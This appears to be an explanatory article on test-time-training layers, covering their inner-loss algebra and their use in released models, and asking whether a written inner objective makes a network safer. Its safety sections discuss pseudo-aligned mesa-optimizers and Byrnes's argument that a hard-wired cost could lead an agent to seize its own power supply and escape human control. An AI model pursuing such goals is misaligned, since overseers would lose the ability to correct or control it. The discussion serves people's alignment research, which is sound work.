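# The inner loss of test-time-training layers as an explicit, designer-fixed goal

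## What does a test-time-training layer compute?

A test-time-training layer, or TTT layer, is a part of a neural network whose memory is itself a small machine-learning model. While the network reads a text, the layer trains this small model on that text, making one small correction per token, and uses it to compute the layer's output. Sun, Li and colleagues proposed the layer for language models in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* in July 2024. "Test time" is the period after training, when people use the finished network. An ordinary network's weights stay fixed during that period, but the small model inside a TTT layer keeps changing and starts over with each new text.

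The designers of a TTT layer write its inner training objective into the program. This makes the layer an unusual case for AI safety, because much of the worry about neural networks concerns goals that nobody wrote and that training may leave among billions of weights, where nobody can simply read them off. A TTT layer has at least one objective that anyone with the source code can read. How useful it is to be able to read this objective depends on what it rewards and how much of the network's behaviour follows from it, so the algebra comes first.

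### Tokens, hidden states and gradient steps

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers to predict the next token. Some layers process each token separately, while sequence layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The information a sequence layer carries forward is its hidden state.

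Sun and colleagues describe every sequence layer by its initial state, a rule for updating the state when a token arrives, and a rule for computing an output from the state. In self-attention, the sequence layer of the Transformer (the standard architecture for language models), the state is a list that gains an entry with every token. In a recurrent layer, the state is a fixed-size block of numbers, and the update rule has to compress each new token into it.

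A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on a piece of data. Its gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. A gradient step moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction to reduce the loss, and the learning rate, η, sets how far. Ordinary training consists of many such steps.

### The update, the loss and the readout

A TTT layer is a recurrent layer whose hidden state is the weights W of a small model f. When token x_t arrives, the layer changes those weights by one gradient step:

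W_t = W_(t-1) − η∇ℓ(W_(t-1); x_t)

The symbol ℓ stands for the inner loss, and ∇ℓ for its gradient with respect to W. To compute the loss, the layer first turns the token into three vectors by multiplying it with three matrices, which the ordinary training of the network has chosen. The key is the small model's training input. The value is its training target. The query is the input that the layer uses to read from the small model. The names come from attention, where the three vectors play similar parts. The inner loss is the squared distance between the small model's answer to the key and the value:

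ℓ(W; x_t) = ||f(key; W) − value||²

For its output, the layer then feeds the query to the updated model:

z_t = f(query; W_t)

The layer updates the small model on each token before using it to compute that token's output, so the token's own key and value affect the output. The loss measures only how closely the small model, given one transformed copy of a token, reproduces another transformed copy of the same token. It is called self-supervised because the training input and target both come from the token itself, without external labels. It contains no term for the next token, the user or any task.

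A short NVIDIA primer calls this a key-value binding loss, and distinguishes the TTT layers that use it from a second family whose inner objective is next-token prediction. According to the primer, people commonly interpret the update as memorising key-value pairs for later retrieval, but NVIDIA's researchers dispute that interpretation. The arithmetic is still easiest to understand in terms of memory.

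Sun and colleagues built two versions of the layer. In TTT-Linear, the small model is a single square matrix. In TTT-MLP, it is a two-layer neural network (a multilayer perceptron) whose middle layer is four times as wide as its input. Both versions normalise the small model's output and add the input back to it to keep the inner training stable.

### A memory of four numbers

In the simplest case, the memory is a 2×2 matrix W, without the normalisation, and its output for a key is W·key. In this example, W starts at zero and the learning rate η is 1/4. The gradient of the inner loss is 2(W·key − value)keyᵀ, where keyᵀ is the key written as a row, so one step adds half of (value − W·key)keyᵀ to W. This adds half of the current error to each column of W, multiplied by the key's entry for that column.

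The first token has the key (1, 0) and the value (0, 2). The empty memory returns (0, 0), so the loss is 0² + 2² = 4. The step adds half of the error, (0, 1), to the first column of W and leaves the second column unchanged, because the key is (1, 0). The memory now returns (0, 1) for the same key, and the loss falls to 1.

A second token arrives with the same key and a different value, (2, 0). The memory still returns (0, 1), which misses the new value by 2 in the first entry and by 1 in the second, for a loss of 4 + 1 = 5. The update adds half of the error, (2, −1), to the first column, which goes from (0, 1) to (1, 0.5). The loss falls to 1.25. A query of (1, 0) now returns (1, 0.5), which is half of the new value plus a quarter of the old one.

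Both steps halved the error and so cut the loss, which is the squared error, to a quarter. At η = 1/2 each step would have removed the whole error, and the query would have returned (2, 0) with no trace of the first token. The layer takes one gradient step on the current token's loss rather than minimising its inner loss, and this step can raise the loss on earlier tokens. The first pair's loss was 1 right after its own write, but rose to 1² + 1.5² = 3.25 after the second write.

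The other half of the matrix is still empty, so a query of (0, 1) returns (0, 0). A query between the two directions, such as (0.6, 0.8), returns a weakened copy of the stored value, (0.6, 0.3). Keys at right angles do not interfere with each other, and a matrix with d columns has room for d of them. In a text longer than d tokens, the layer has to overwrite something.

### Two losses and the rules that follow from them

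The partial erasure in the second step comes from the choice of loss. The squared-error loss, ||Wk − v||² with k for the key and v for the value, measures a distance, so its gradient contains the memory's current prediction. One gradient step on it with a linear memory is the delta rule:

W_t = W_(t-1) − β(W_(t-1)k_t − v_t)k_tᵀ

The step size β equals 2η here, so it is 1/2 in the example. (Many papers put a factor of one half in front of the loss, which makes β equal to η.) *Muir* (2026), a paper on a newer layer of this family, credits the rule to Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff, who published it in 1960. It describes the step as erasing the current prediction before writing the new value. When β is below 1 and the key has length one, the step erases only part of the prediction, as in the example.

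The other common choice is the dot-product loss:

ℓ(W; x_t) = −v_t · (W k_t)

It rewards overlap between the prediction and the value without measuring an error. The loss falls whenever the prediction grows in the direction of the value, even when the prediction is already too long. Its gradient is −v_t k_tᵀ, in which W does not appear at all, so a step just adds the new pair on top of whatever the memory holds. With a step size of 1 that gives linear attention:

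W_t = W_(t-1) + v_t k_tᵀ, with the readout z_t = W_t q_t

The name comes from another way to derive the same formula. Ordinary attention compares a query with every stored key, turns the scores into proportions with a function called the softmax, and averages the values using those proportions as weights. Without the softmax, one running sum can replace the list of keys and values.

After the memory processes the example's two tokens under the dot-product loss with a step size of 1/2, the query (1, 0) returns (1, 1). This output contains both values at equal strength, so neither has been erased. The goals themselves also differ. The squared-error loss has a minimum of zero, which it reaches when the memory returns exactly the right value, whereas the dot-product loss has no minimum and would keep falling without limit if one token were repeated endlessly.

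In practice the difference between the two is smaller. Training on one token at a time is slow on modern chips, because each gradient depends on the weights from the previous step. Sun and colleagues therefore process tokens in groups of 16 and compute every gradient in a group at the weights from the group's start. If the two example tokens fell into one group, both errors would be computed against the empty memory. Neither write would erase any of the other, and the query would return (1, 1), just as with the dot-product loss. Sun and colleagues proved that the squared-error loss yields exactly linear attention when the group is the entire text and the memory starts at zero.

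Using smaller groups improved predictions more than any other change Sun and colleagues made on the way from linear attention to TTT-Linear. In a network with 125 million parameters, going from one group of 2,048 tokens to groups of 16 lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, from 14.05 to 12.35.

### The inner loop and the outer loop

A network with TTT layers contains two trainings, one inside the other. Sun and colleagues call them the inner loop and the outer loop.

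| | Inner loop | Outer loop |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The weights W of each small model | The rest of the network |
| Data | The tokens of one text | A large collection of texts |
| Objective | The inner loss | Predicting the next token |
| When it runs | Whenever the network reads, in training and in use | Before release |

In older terminology, the weights of the small models are fast weights, which change with every token, and the rest are slow weights, which stay fixed once the outer loop has ended. The layer resets its fast weights W to the same starting point for each new sequence, so what the small model learned from one user's document does not carry over to the next.

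The outer loop works as it does for any language model. The network predicts the next token, a loss scores the prediction, and the training program computes how to change each slow weight to lower that loss. But here the prediction also depends on the inner gradient steps. In the first write of the example, the key (1, 0) led to a readout of (0, 1). If the slow weights had produced the slightly longer key (1.1, 0), the same query would have read (0, 1.1), because the key is part of the gradient used for the write. To compute how a small change in the slow weights affects the output, the training program has to differentiate the inner gradient step itself, which is why people say that training such a network takes gradients of gradients. The technique comes from meta-learning, the study of models that learn how to learn. Standard software can handle it because a gradient is itself a formula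 made of differentiable pieces.

The inner objective is therefore subordinate to the outer one. The outer loop adjusts the slow weights so that the inner steps help predict the next token. In Sun and colleagues' design, it does not separately reward a low inner loss.

### Why the layers were built

Test-time-training layers were designed to reduce the computation needed to process long texts. Self-attention stores a key and a value for every token so far and scans them all for each new one, so the work per token grows with the length of the text and the total work grows with its square. A recurrent layer does the same amount of work for every token because its state has a fixed size, but it has to compress the text into that state, and older recurrent layers did this badly. Sun and colleagues started from the observation that training on next-token prediction already compresses an enormous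 body of text into a language model's weights while keeping much of its structure. They reasoned that gradient descent might also compress a long context well, with a constant amount of work per token.

Sun and colleagues trained networks of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters and compared them with a Transformer and with Mamba, a leading recurrent architecture of the time. On short texts of about 2,000 tokens, TTT-Linear, Mamba and the Transformer performed about equally well for the same amount of computation. A good model should predict late tokens better than early ones, since it has more context to use. On books, the Transformer and both TTT versions kept improving up to 32,000 tokens, while Mamba stopped after about 16,000. TTT-MLP made better use of long texts than TTT-Linear, but it was slow in practice because its small model has more weights, and moving them in and out of a chip's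 memory took too long. Sun and colleagues left open whether anyone could overcome this.

With a linear memory, a chip can process many tokens at once and still get the exact token-by-token result, but this is hard with a nonlinear memory because each gradient depends in a complicated way on all the steps before it. *ParaTTT* (Loo, Tumma and colleagues, 2026) starts from a guess at all the gradients in a text and refines it in a few parallel passes. With two refinements on texts of 4,000 tokens, this method computed the inner loop 32 times as fast as TTT-MLP at the same accuracy, and a full network of 340 million parameters trained 4.9 times as fast. At 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters, the networks had lower perplexity than two strong recurrent designs with linear memories. Those are still small networks, and the layers that companies have put into very large models use linear memories.

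### From fast weights to released models

Sun and colleagues place their layer in a line of work that goes back to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut experimented with networks that had a second, quickly changing set of weights. Jürgen Schmidhuber later proposed that a slow network could learn to program the fast weights of another. These ideas reached language modelling around 2020, when Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues published linear attention. In 2021, Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Schmidhuber pointed out that linear attention amounts to a fast-weight programmer, and they replaced its purely additive write with the delta rule in a layer now called DeltaNet. According to Sun and colleagues, DeltaNet is TTT-Linear with groups of one token and without the normalisation and the added input. Sun and colleagues contributed the general recipe, in which any small model can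 serve as the memory.

DeltaNet's successor, Gated DeltaNet, is the version that has spread. It adds a decay, so that the whole memory fades a little before each write:

W_t = α_t W_(t-1)(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

The matrix I is the identity, which leaves a vector unchanged. When the decay α_t is 1, this is the delta rule with its terms rearranged. Both α_t and β_t are numbers that the network computes for each token. With a decay of 0.9 before the second write, the example memory would have returned (1, 0.45) instead of (1, 0.5). *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026), from NVIDIA, modifies the rule to separate the strength of the erasure from the strength of the write.

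Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3-Next on 11 September 2025 (Qwen, 2026). VentureBeat's *DeepSeek, who?* reported at the time that it was the team's first model to mix Gated DeltaNet with attention. Qwen3.5, from February 2026, and Qwen3.6 kept the Gated DeltaNet layer, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Deutscher (2026) reports in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations* that Qwen4-Max, a large model Alibaba introduced in November 2026, also uses the layer.

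The Chinese company Moonshot AI uses a close relative, Kimi Delta Attention, in which different parts of the memory fade at different rates. It first appeared in Kimi Linear, a 2025 experimental model, and Kimi (2026) announced it in July 2026 as a foundation of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Three of every four attention layers in K3 are of this type, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, from the publisher of *The Batch*. Moonshot has since released K3's weights. The Russian company Yandex has also released the weights of its own model with the same layer, which it describes in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026).

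According to the model card that Qwen published for Qwen3.8 in August 2026, 69 of the model's 92 blocks use Gated DeltaNet and 23 use attention. Each Gated DeltaNet layer has 128 separate memories, each a 128-by-128 matrix, so the model has 8,832 memories in total, all of which take a delta-rule step at every token. This design saves storage on long texts, because the memories of one layer hold about 2.1 million numbers regardless of the text's length. An attention layer stores 2,048 numbers per token, so it exceeds that size after 1,024 tokens and reaches about 537 million numbers at the model's standard limit of 262,144 tokens.

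These models are test-time-training networks in the mathematical sense, but two features make it harder to say that they have an explicit goal. First, a quarter of the sequence layers in Qwen3.8 and Kimi K3 are attention layers, which keep their list of keys and values and take no gradient step on an inner loss. Second, a program for a delta-rule layer such as Gated DeltaNet need not contain a loss function, because the programmer can write the finished update directly. A reader then has to know the algebra above to recognise the squared-error loss behind the update. By contrast, the sample code that Sun and colleagues give for their layer defines the loss as a named function and computes its gradient.

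## Why would a goal written into the code be safer?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains how a neural network could come to pursue a goal that no programmer chose. The case for writing the goal into the code is easiest to follow as a response to that argument.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that searches through outputs, plans, strategies or other candidates for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The definition concerns the algorithm inside the system, so behaviour alone cannot settle whether something is an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle but runs no search, because its designer did the searching when comparing possible caps. Likewise, image classifiers generally make few errors because training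 selected them for it, without running any search themselves.

Some networks might run a search of their own, for example by predicting the results of several plans and picking one. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer and the criterion its search uses the mesa-objective. The training algorithm is the base optimizer, and the criterion it uses to choose among possible networks is the base objective. For a language model, the base optimizer is the outer loop and the base objective is next-token prediction.

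Programmers write the base objective, but they have no place to write a mesa-objective, because training selects networks by their outputs. In symbols:

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ is the network's weights, π_θ is its policy (its mapping from situations to actions), and E is an average over situations. Training picks the θ whose policy scores best on the base objective. The mesa-objective affects the score only through the policy, so two mesa-objectives that produce the same policy on the training data get the same score.

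In the paper's example, a network learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. The reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, so a network that searches for doors and a network that searches for red things earn the same reward in every training maze. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the door-seeking network still finds the door, while the red-seeking network navigates just as competently to the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues call the red-seeking network pseudo-aligned, meaning its objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not in all new situations.

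More informative data would not always help. Suppose a reward depends on a lamp being lit, and the only way to light it is to press a button and wait ten seconds. The delay makes it possible to tell from the data that the reward depends on the light rather than the button. But a network that maximises button presses and one that maximises light would both press the button as often as they can and earn the same reward.

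Once training ends, the network's outputs no longer depend on the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect a mesa-optimizer in an unfamiliar situation to keep pursuing its mesa-objective. If they are right, the mesa-objective is the most useful thing to know about such a network, but people cannot learn it from the training record. A designer who wrote both the search and its objective into the program would know the objective from the start. The formula would stay the same in unfamiliar situations, and a reviewer could check it for dangers before release. The designer could also choose an objective so limited in scope that pursuing it to an extreme would do little harm. The network could still adapt to new inputs while it runs, but the goal of that adaptation would come from the designer rather than from training.

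### Building the optimizer in

Hubinger and colleagues consider this option, which they call hard-coded optimization, in two short passages. Both are cautious, and neither reports an experiment.

The earlier passage is about whether training produces mesa-optimizers at all. If designers build in an optimization algorithm and the network supplies only the objective, the network has less need to develop its own optimizer. The example is Monte Carlo tree search, a method of exploring possible moves that programmers build into game-playing systems. In this version, the designers write the search but training still shapes the goal, so it meets only half of the requirement in the argument above.

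A toy model in the paper helps to show what the suggestion depends on. Suppose that an environment has N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has a budget of P bits of optimization, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. Producing a network that can do x bits of optimization on the spot costs f(x) of those bits, and training has to spread the rest over all N kinds of situation. Each situation then receives:

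(P − f(x))/N + x

As a made-up example, suppose training can apply 1,000 bits of optimization, and producing a network that does 10 bits of its own in each situation uses 200 of them. If there are 10 kinds of situation, training does better without the learned optimizer, with 100 bits per situation instead of 80 + 10 = 90. If there are 100 kinds, it does better with the learned optimizer, with 8 + 10 = 18 bits per situation instead of 10. Diverse environments therefore favour mesa-optimizers.

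Suppose designers build in a search worth another 10 bits per situation. With 100 kinds of situation, the totals become 28 and 20, so the learned optimizer is still ahead by 8. Built-in optimization reduces the advantage of learned optimization only if returns diminish, either because the task needs only so much optimization or because both optimizers would do the same job. Hubinger and colleagues seem to mean something like this when they refer to built-in optimization that is relevant to the task. Tree search plausibly replaces whatever search a chess network would otherwise have to learn. It is less clear what fitting a memory to keys and values would replace, and only experiments on trained networks can settle that.

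In the same part of the paper, however, Hubinger and colleagues expect networks that can save and recall information to develop mesa-optimizers more easily, because a search can then store intermediate results and continue over many steps. They give a recurrent network as a simple example. TTT layers are also recurrent, so building in one optimizer this way could make it easier for another to develop.

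Hubinger and colleagues suggest that hard-coding the optimization might let designers specify the mesa-objective directly, or train it directly. For the trained version, they imagine a model that learns to predict the base objective, combined with a powerful built-in search that uses its predictions. Training would then penalise a wrong prediction even when it happened to lead to good behaviour, which removes one source of pseudo-alignment. The training data would still be ambiguous. In the maze, "door" and "red" predict the reward equally well, so the model could learn either, and if it learned "red", the built-in search would head for the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that a learned model of the objective remains underdetermined outside the training distribution.

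Specifying the objective by hand avoids that ambiguity, but someone then has to write a program that recognises a door. This is tedious for a door, and nobody knows how to do it for something like human welfare. Any mistake in the formula would also be permanent, because the formula is.

### Where a test-time-training layer fits

A TTT layer has an optimizer built in. Hubinger and colleagues count ordinary learning algorithms as optimizers because these algorithms search through possible weights and improve them with respect to an objective, and the inner loop does this to the fast weights W. The closest precedent in their paper, discussed in a footnote, is Universal Planning Networks, a learned system from 2018 that runs gradient descent as part of its own computation. They describe its optimization as "built-in", but they think a sufficiently expressive network could learn all of it, including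 the internal optimization steps.

The inner loss still does not match the definition of a mesa-objective. The base optimizer finds a mesa-objective, while programmers wrote the form of the inner loss. A mesa-objective is also used to choose between possible outputs, whereas the inner loss is used to choose between possible settings of a memory. This second difference matters more for safety. Mesa-objectives were a major concern because they determine what the network does in new situations, and the argument does not establish that an objective for a memory has the same influence.

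### Five claims that can fail separately

When someone says that a TTT layer is safer because its goal is explicit, they are making several claims at once:

1. The program contains the objective.
2. Designers fixed the objective, and training cannot change it.
3. The objective is narrow.
4. People can inspect it and learn something useful from it.
5. The whole system is safer because of it.

Evidence that a program contains an objective has to come from its computation. Describing the layer as if it were minimising something is not enough, since, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, even a bottle cap is perfect at the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. The layer's update must be the gradient of the stated loss, so that changing the loss changes the update as the algebra predicts. The original TTT layer meets this standard by construction, while Gated DeltaNet meets it only because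 algebra shows that its update matches the gradient of a loss.

To tell whether designers fixed the objective, we have to check each symbol in the formula, since some are constants in the program and others are learned in training. One could test this by training the same code on two different collections of text and comparing what the resulting losses penalise. If they penalise different things, the designers fixed only the form of the objective. This may well be true of TTT layers, because trained matrices produce both the key and the value.

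How narrow a loss is depends on which differences can change its value. If the key, the value and the memory are the same, the squared distance between the memory's output and the value is the same whether the user is safe or in danger. One can check that a loss is narrow by listing its inputs and seeing how far into the future it reaches, which is quick for a single layer. This check provides little evidence about a network with dozens of such layers, because many narrow parts can do something broad together. That evidence would have to come from the behaviour of the whole network.

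Inspection could be tested by having two people predict how the layer responds to a new input or to a change in the program. One would have the loss, the code and the current fast weights, and the other only the layer's past inputs and outputs. If the first person predicted better, that would be good evidence that inspection is useful. It would also help to compare the result with ordinary networks, where an inspector has to recover any objective from the trained weights.

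The claim that the system is safer does not follow from the other four. Designers also write the next-token prediction objective, training cannot alter it, and anyone can read it, yet the worry about mesa-objectives is about networks trained this way. Unlike that objective, an inner loss keeps operating after release, which is an advantage. To show that this makes a network safer, researchers would have to either prove that the loss limits what the network can output or compare networks of similar ability with and without a written inner loss, on failures that matter, such as going for red objects when the doors are blue. Hubinger and colleagues do neither, since they deliberately kept to theoretical considerations.

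### A written goal for a whole agent

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun proposed a much more ambitious design of the same general kind, an agent made of separate modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts how that state would change under a proposed series of actions. A cost module then assigns the predicted states a number that LeCun describes as the agent's level of discomfort. An actor module searches for the series of actions with the lowest predicted cost and carries out the first of them.

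The cost has two parts, the intrinsic cost and the critic. The intrinsic cost contains the agent's basic drives and is hard-wired, so training cannot change it. LeCun suggests that it could be high near extreme heat or when the agent wields a dangerous tool, and low when people nearby show joy. The critic is a trained module that predicts future intrinsic costs.

Later versions separate the task from the safety rules. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) combined a task objective, which measures the distance to a goal, with "immutable" guardrail objectives that apply to every predicted state. He presented this as a route to systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". His examples of guardrails in 2025 ranged from empathy and subservience to humans down to simple rules such as not running people over, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers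 to design AI with nurturing instincts*. LeCun (2026) kept both kinds of objective in *World Models*, an April lecture at Brown University. Brown University (2026) reported his view that a system that acts without being able to predict the consequences might be dangerous.

Training can still influence the system's goals in at least three places in this design. The intrinsic cost is a fixed function, but its inputs are descriptions of the world from other modules, which can be trained. Another module, the configurator, may adjust the intrinsic cost to produce different behaviour at different times. In the hierarchical version, each level of planning generates goals for the level below. In LeCun's example of a trip from New York to Paris, a designer might specify "distance to Paris", but the system itself would generate "distance to the airport".

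Steven Byrnes (2023) makes a more basic objection in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that an architecture like LeCun's could lead to controllable and kind AI. But nobody knows what code to put in the intrinsic cost module, and he thinks LeCun's brief suggestions would probably produce an agent that tries to escape human control.

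Byrnes bases his argument partly on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal makes it useful to stay in operation and to gain resources and control. LeCun lists hunger, pain and curiosity among the possible drives. If a low battery counts as hunger, and the agent predicts that people might not recharge it, plans that secure its own power supply have a lower predicted cost than plans that rely on people. Byrnes argues that removing hunger from the list would not solve the problem, because an agent with the goal of designing a better solar cell would have similar reasons to seek control.

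The social drives are supposed to counteract this, and Byrnes tries to work out how to program them. People could watch video from the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby humans are feeling joy or are in pain. A neural network could learn to predict a weighted average of the ratings, and the designers could then freeze its weights and put it in the cost module. The module would then be immutable, but its content would still come from training. It might give an excellent score to a room full of people strapped to beds on heroin drips, thanking the robot for keeping the drug flowing.

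Hard-wiring an objective stops it from drifting but doesn't make it correct. Hubinger and colleagues' caveat about learned objectives fully applies here, and the planner makes the problem worse. A planner that considers a very wide range of actions will tend to find the situations that the frozen network mistakenly scores well. The trained critic has the same weakness, because it must estimate the cost of plans unlike any it was trained on.

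A reply post, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, proposes changes to H-JEPA, LeCun's hierarchical world model, that might meet these objections. Its author concedes that the design is not provably safe, but adds that the common alternatives, such as training on human feedback, aren't either. That is a reasonable defence of continuing to work on the design, but it gives little support to the claim, suggested by LeCun's "by design", that a hard-wired cost is safer than those alternatives. LeCun's later guardrails do not answer Byrnes either. "Don't run people over" is a much clearer rule than "empathy", but a robot still needs some way to recognise a person, and today that means a trained network.

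How much of this applies to TTT layers depends on what the objective scores. LeCun's objective scores predicted states of the world. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, he describes specifying a desired target state and using optimization to find the actions that lead there. A TTT loss scores how well a memory fits a key and a value. The inner gradient step holds both fixed and changes only W. When a language model writes text, its outputs become its later inputs, so in principle some outputs would lead to smaller later inner losses than others. But the inner step does not calculate that effect, so the inner loop cannot select outputs to reduce those losses. Byrnes's argument about power supplies therefore does not apply to the inner loss. His point about unfamiliar inputs partly applies, since the trained matrices may produce odd keys and values on unusual text, but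 the inner loop does not steer the model toward such text.

The inner loss also controls far less than the cost function in LeCun's agent. Every action that agent plans comes from the search, so its cost function, correct or not, would shape everything it plans to do. In a network with TTT layers, the inner loss determines what each memory stores, but the slow weights determine what the network does with it. If such a network learned to navigate the mazes with red doors, someone could verify every inner loss in it and still not know whether its goal was to reach doors or red things.

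## Which parts of the inner loss are fixed by designers, and which are learned?

The inner loss of a TTT layer fits on one line of code. Designers write that line, but two of its symbols stand for matrices that training fills in. Written out in full, the loss for a token x is:

ℓ(W; x) = ||f(θ_K x; W) − θ_V x||²

Here θ_K x is the key and θ_V x is the value. The designers decide that the loss is a squared distance, that the memory f is a matrix or a small network, and that its input and target are both linear projections of the same token. The outer loop learns θ_K and θ_V. It also learns θ_Q, the matrix that produces the query and does not appear in the loss.

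The outer loop learns the θ matrices, although Sun and colleagues call them "hyper-parameters" of the inner loss, a word that usually means settings a person picks before training. In the sample code, the loss function belongs to a class named Task, which also holds the three matrices as trainable parameters, so training the network also changes the task.

Training also shapes the input token x. In the first layer, x is an embedding, a vector that training has assigned to that token. In higher layers, x is the output of the layers below. Even if designers removed θ_V and required the memory to reproduce x itself, training would still determine what x contains.

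| Fixed by designers | Learned in training | Set by each input |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance between prediction and target | θ_V, which defines the target | The value, θ_V x |
| Linear projection as the memory's input | θ_K, which defines that input | The key, θ_K x |
| Readout through a separate projection | θ_Q, which defines the readout | The query, θ_Q x |
| Shape of the memory f | Starting weights W_0 | Current weights W_t |
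| Gradient descent in groups of 16 tokens, with a maximum learning rate | θ_lr, which sets the rate for each token | The learning rate η(x) |

### One line of code, three tasks

Suppose a token has two features, x = (3, 1), and the memory is a single number W that starts at zero. If θ_K is (0, 1), the key is 1. At a learning rate of 1/4, each step halves the error, as in the earlier example.

The same code stores different numbers depending on how training has set θ_V. If θ_V is (1, 0), the value is 3. The loss starts at 9, and the step moves W to 1.5, which lowers the loss to 2.25. If θ_V is (0, 1), the value is 1, and the same step stores 0.5. If θ_V is (0, 0), the value is 0. An empty memory already returns 0, so the loss is zero and the layer stores nothing.

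The layer can also have a high loss while storing nothing. With θ_V at (1, 0) and θ_K at (0, 0), the key is 0, so the memory returns 0 whatever W is. The gradient contains the key as a factor, so it is also 0, W never changes, and the loss stays at 9. Neither a loss of 0 nor a loss of 9 is enough to tell whether the memory has stored anything.

Training can also produce mixtures that don't correspond to any named feature. With θ_V at (0.5, −2), the value is −0.5, which matches neither feature. In a model like Qwen3.8, each value has 128 entries, and each entry can mix every number in x. Designers therefore fix the form of the objective, but most of its content comes from training.

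### Why training chooses the task

Sun and colleagues made this division deliberately. They consider the self-supervised task arguably the most important part of the design because it determines which features the memory learns. They start with a simple version in which the memory receives a corrupted copy of the token and must restore the original. Then they let θ_K determine the corruption. They add θ_V because some of the information in a token may not be worth remembering.

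The layer's purpose is to help predict the next token, so Sun and colleagues optimise the task directly for that purpose instead of choosing both matrices by hand, which would rely on human intuition about what a memory should store. The possible settings of the three matrices form a family of reconstruction tasks, and Sun and colleagues describe the outer loop as "selecting a task from this family". They expect later designs to try larger and different families.

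The idea comes from a preliminary 2023 paper by Sun and colleagues, with experiments on image recognition. It calls two tasks "aligned" if getting better at the self-supervised one also improves the main one, a much narrower meaning than the word has in AI safety. Finding aligned tasks had taken ingenuity and trial and error. Learning the self-supervised task removes the bottleneck of ingenuity, which does not grow with data and computing power.

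Learning the inner objective also makes it harder to interpret, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 paper. Other researchers had explained how Transformers learn from examples in a prompt by showing that they can imitate known procedures, such as linear regression on labelled pairs. Sun and colleagues contrast this with their own "mostly learned" inner objective and call the result "less interpretable but more practical".

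At first sight, the 2023 loss left less to training. Its target was the token itself, and a learned decoder θ_g translated the memory's output before the comparison. For a linear memory, leaving out a constant factor, the loss was:

ℓ(W; x) = ||θ_gᵀ W θ_φ x − x||²

The matrix θ_φ has the same role as θ_K. With the fixed target, one gradient step from an empty memory adds a multiple of (θ_g x)(θ_φ x)ᵀ. The 2024 loss adds a multiple of (θ_V x)(θ_K x)ᵀ, which is the same update if θ_g = θ_V and θ_φ = θ_K. The decoder θ_g could therefore select what the memory stored, as θ_V does, even though the target was fixed.

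The loss in the 2024 version is a worse measure of how much of the token the memory keeps, because the learned matrix moved from the decoder to the target. If θ_g is zero in the 2023 version, the memory stores nothing and the loss for the token (3, 1) stays at 3² + 1² = 10, so the loss includes everything the memory missed. In the 2024 version, setting θ_V to zero brings the loss to zero.

### Nothing keeps the loss meaningful

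The outer loop changes θ_V to improve next-token prediction, whether the inner loss rises or falls. It does not reward targets for being recognisable to a person.

Training does not have to settle on one scale for the target. Suppose it doubles θ_V in the example, so that the target is 6 instead of 3. A linear memory that starts empty then ends up with weights twice as large. If the next layer halves what it reads, the network's predictions stay the same, but the inner loss is four times as large. A change of sign can cancel in the same way. Sun and colleagues' layers normalise the memory's output, which blocks this particular change, but the plain linear layer allows it. Interpreting a target therefore requires studying θ_V together with the later weights that use the readout.

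A trained θ_V might pick out something recognisable, such as the name of the person speaking. Only studying the trained network could show this, because the source code is the same either way. Designers who want a target with a fixed meaning can take one from the text, such as the actual next token.

### The starting weights and the learning rate

The outer loop also learns W_0, the weights every memory starts with on a new text. Unless W_0 is zero, the memory starts with associations that come from neither the text nor the inner loss, and some of them may persist and affect the output.

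The learning rate depends on both training and the current token:

η(x) = η_base σ(θ_lr · x)

Designers set the base learning rate η_base to 1 for TTT-Linear and 0.1 for TTT-MLP. The outer loop learns the vector θ_lr. The function σ squeezes the dot product of θ_lr and a token into the range from 0 to 1, and the result scales η_base for that token. For the token (3, 1), a θ_lr of (2, 0) gives σ(6), or about 0.998, so the token gets nearly the full rate. A θ_lr of (−2, 0) gives about 0.002, so the token barely changes the memory, even though the loss formula is the same.

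The learning rate is more than a technical detail of how the layer pursues its goal. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *It's All Connected*, point out that a gradient step is the exact solution of a small optimization problem:

W_t = argmin_W ⟨W − W_(t-1), ∇ℓ⟩ + (1/2η)||W − W_(t-1)||²

The first term is a linear approximation of the loss on the current token. The second penalises any change to the memory, which protects information stored from earlier tokens. The learning rate sets the balance between the two. On this view, the layer's goal has two parts, fitting the new token and preserving the old ones, and training determines how much weight each part gets for each token.

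Even if designers fixed the rate by hand, training could still influence this decision. *ViT³* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that with a linear memory and the squared-error loss, multiplying the rate by four has the same effect on the write as doubling both the key and the value. Training could therefore, in principle, offset the fixed rate by rescaling θ_K and θ_V, though Han and colleagues note that this may be hard to learn. Designers can prevent this by forcing every key to have length one, as many recent layers do.

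How much do the learned parts help? Sun and colleagues built up TTT-Linear from ordinary linear attention in a network of 125 million parameters, adding one change at a time:

| Version | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Linear attention as first published | 15.91 |
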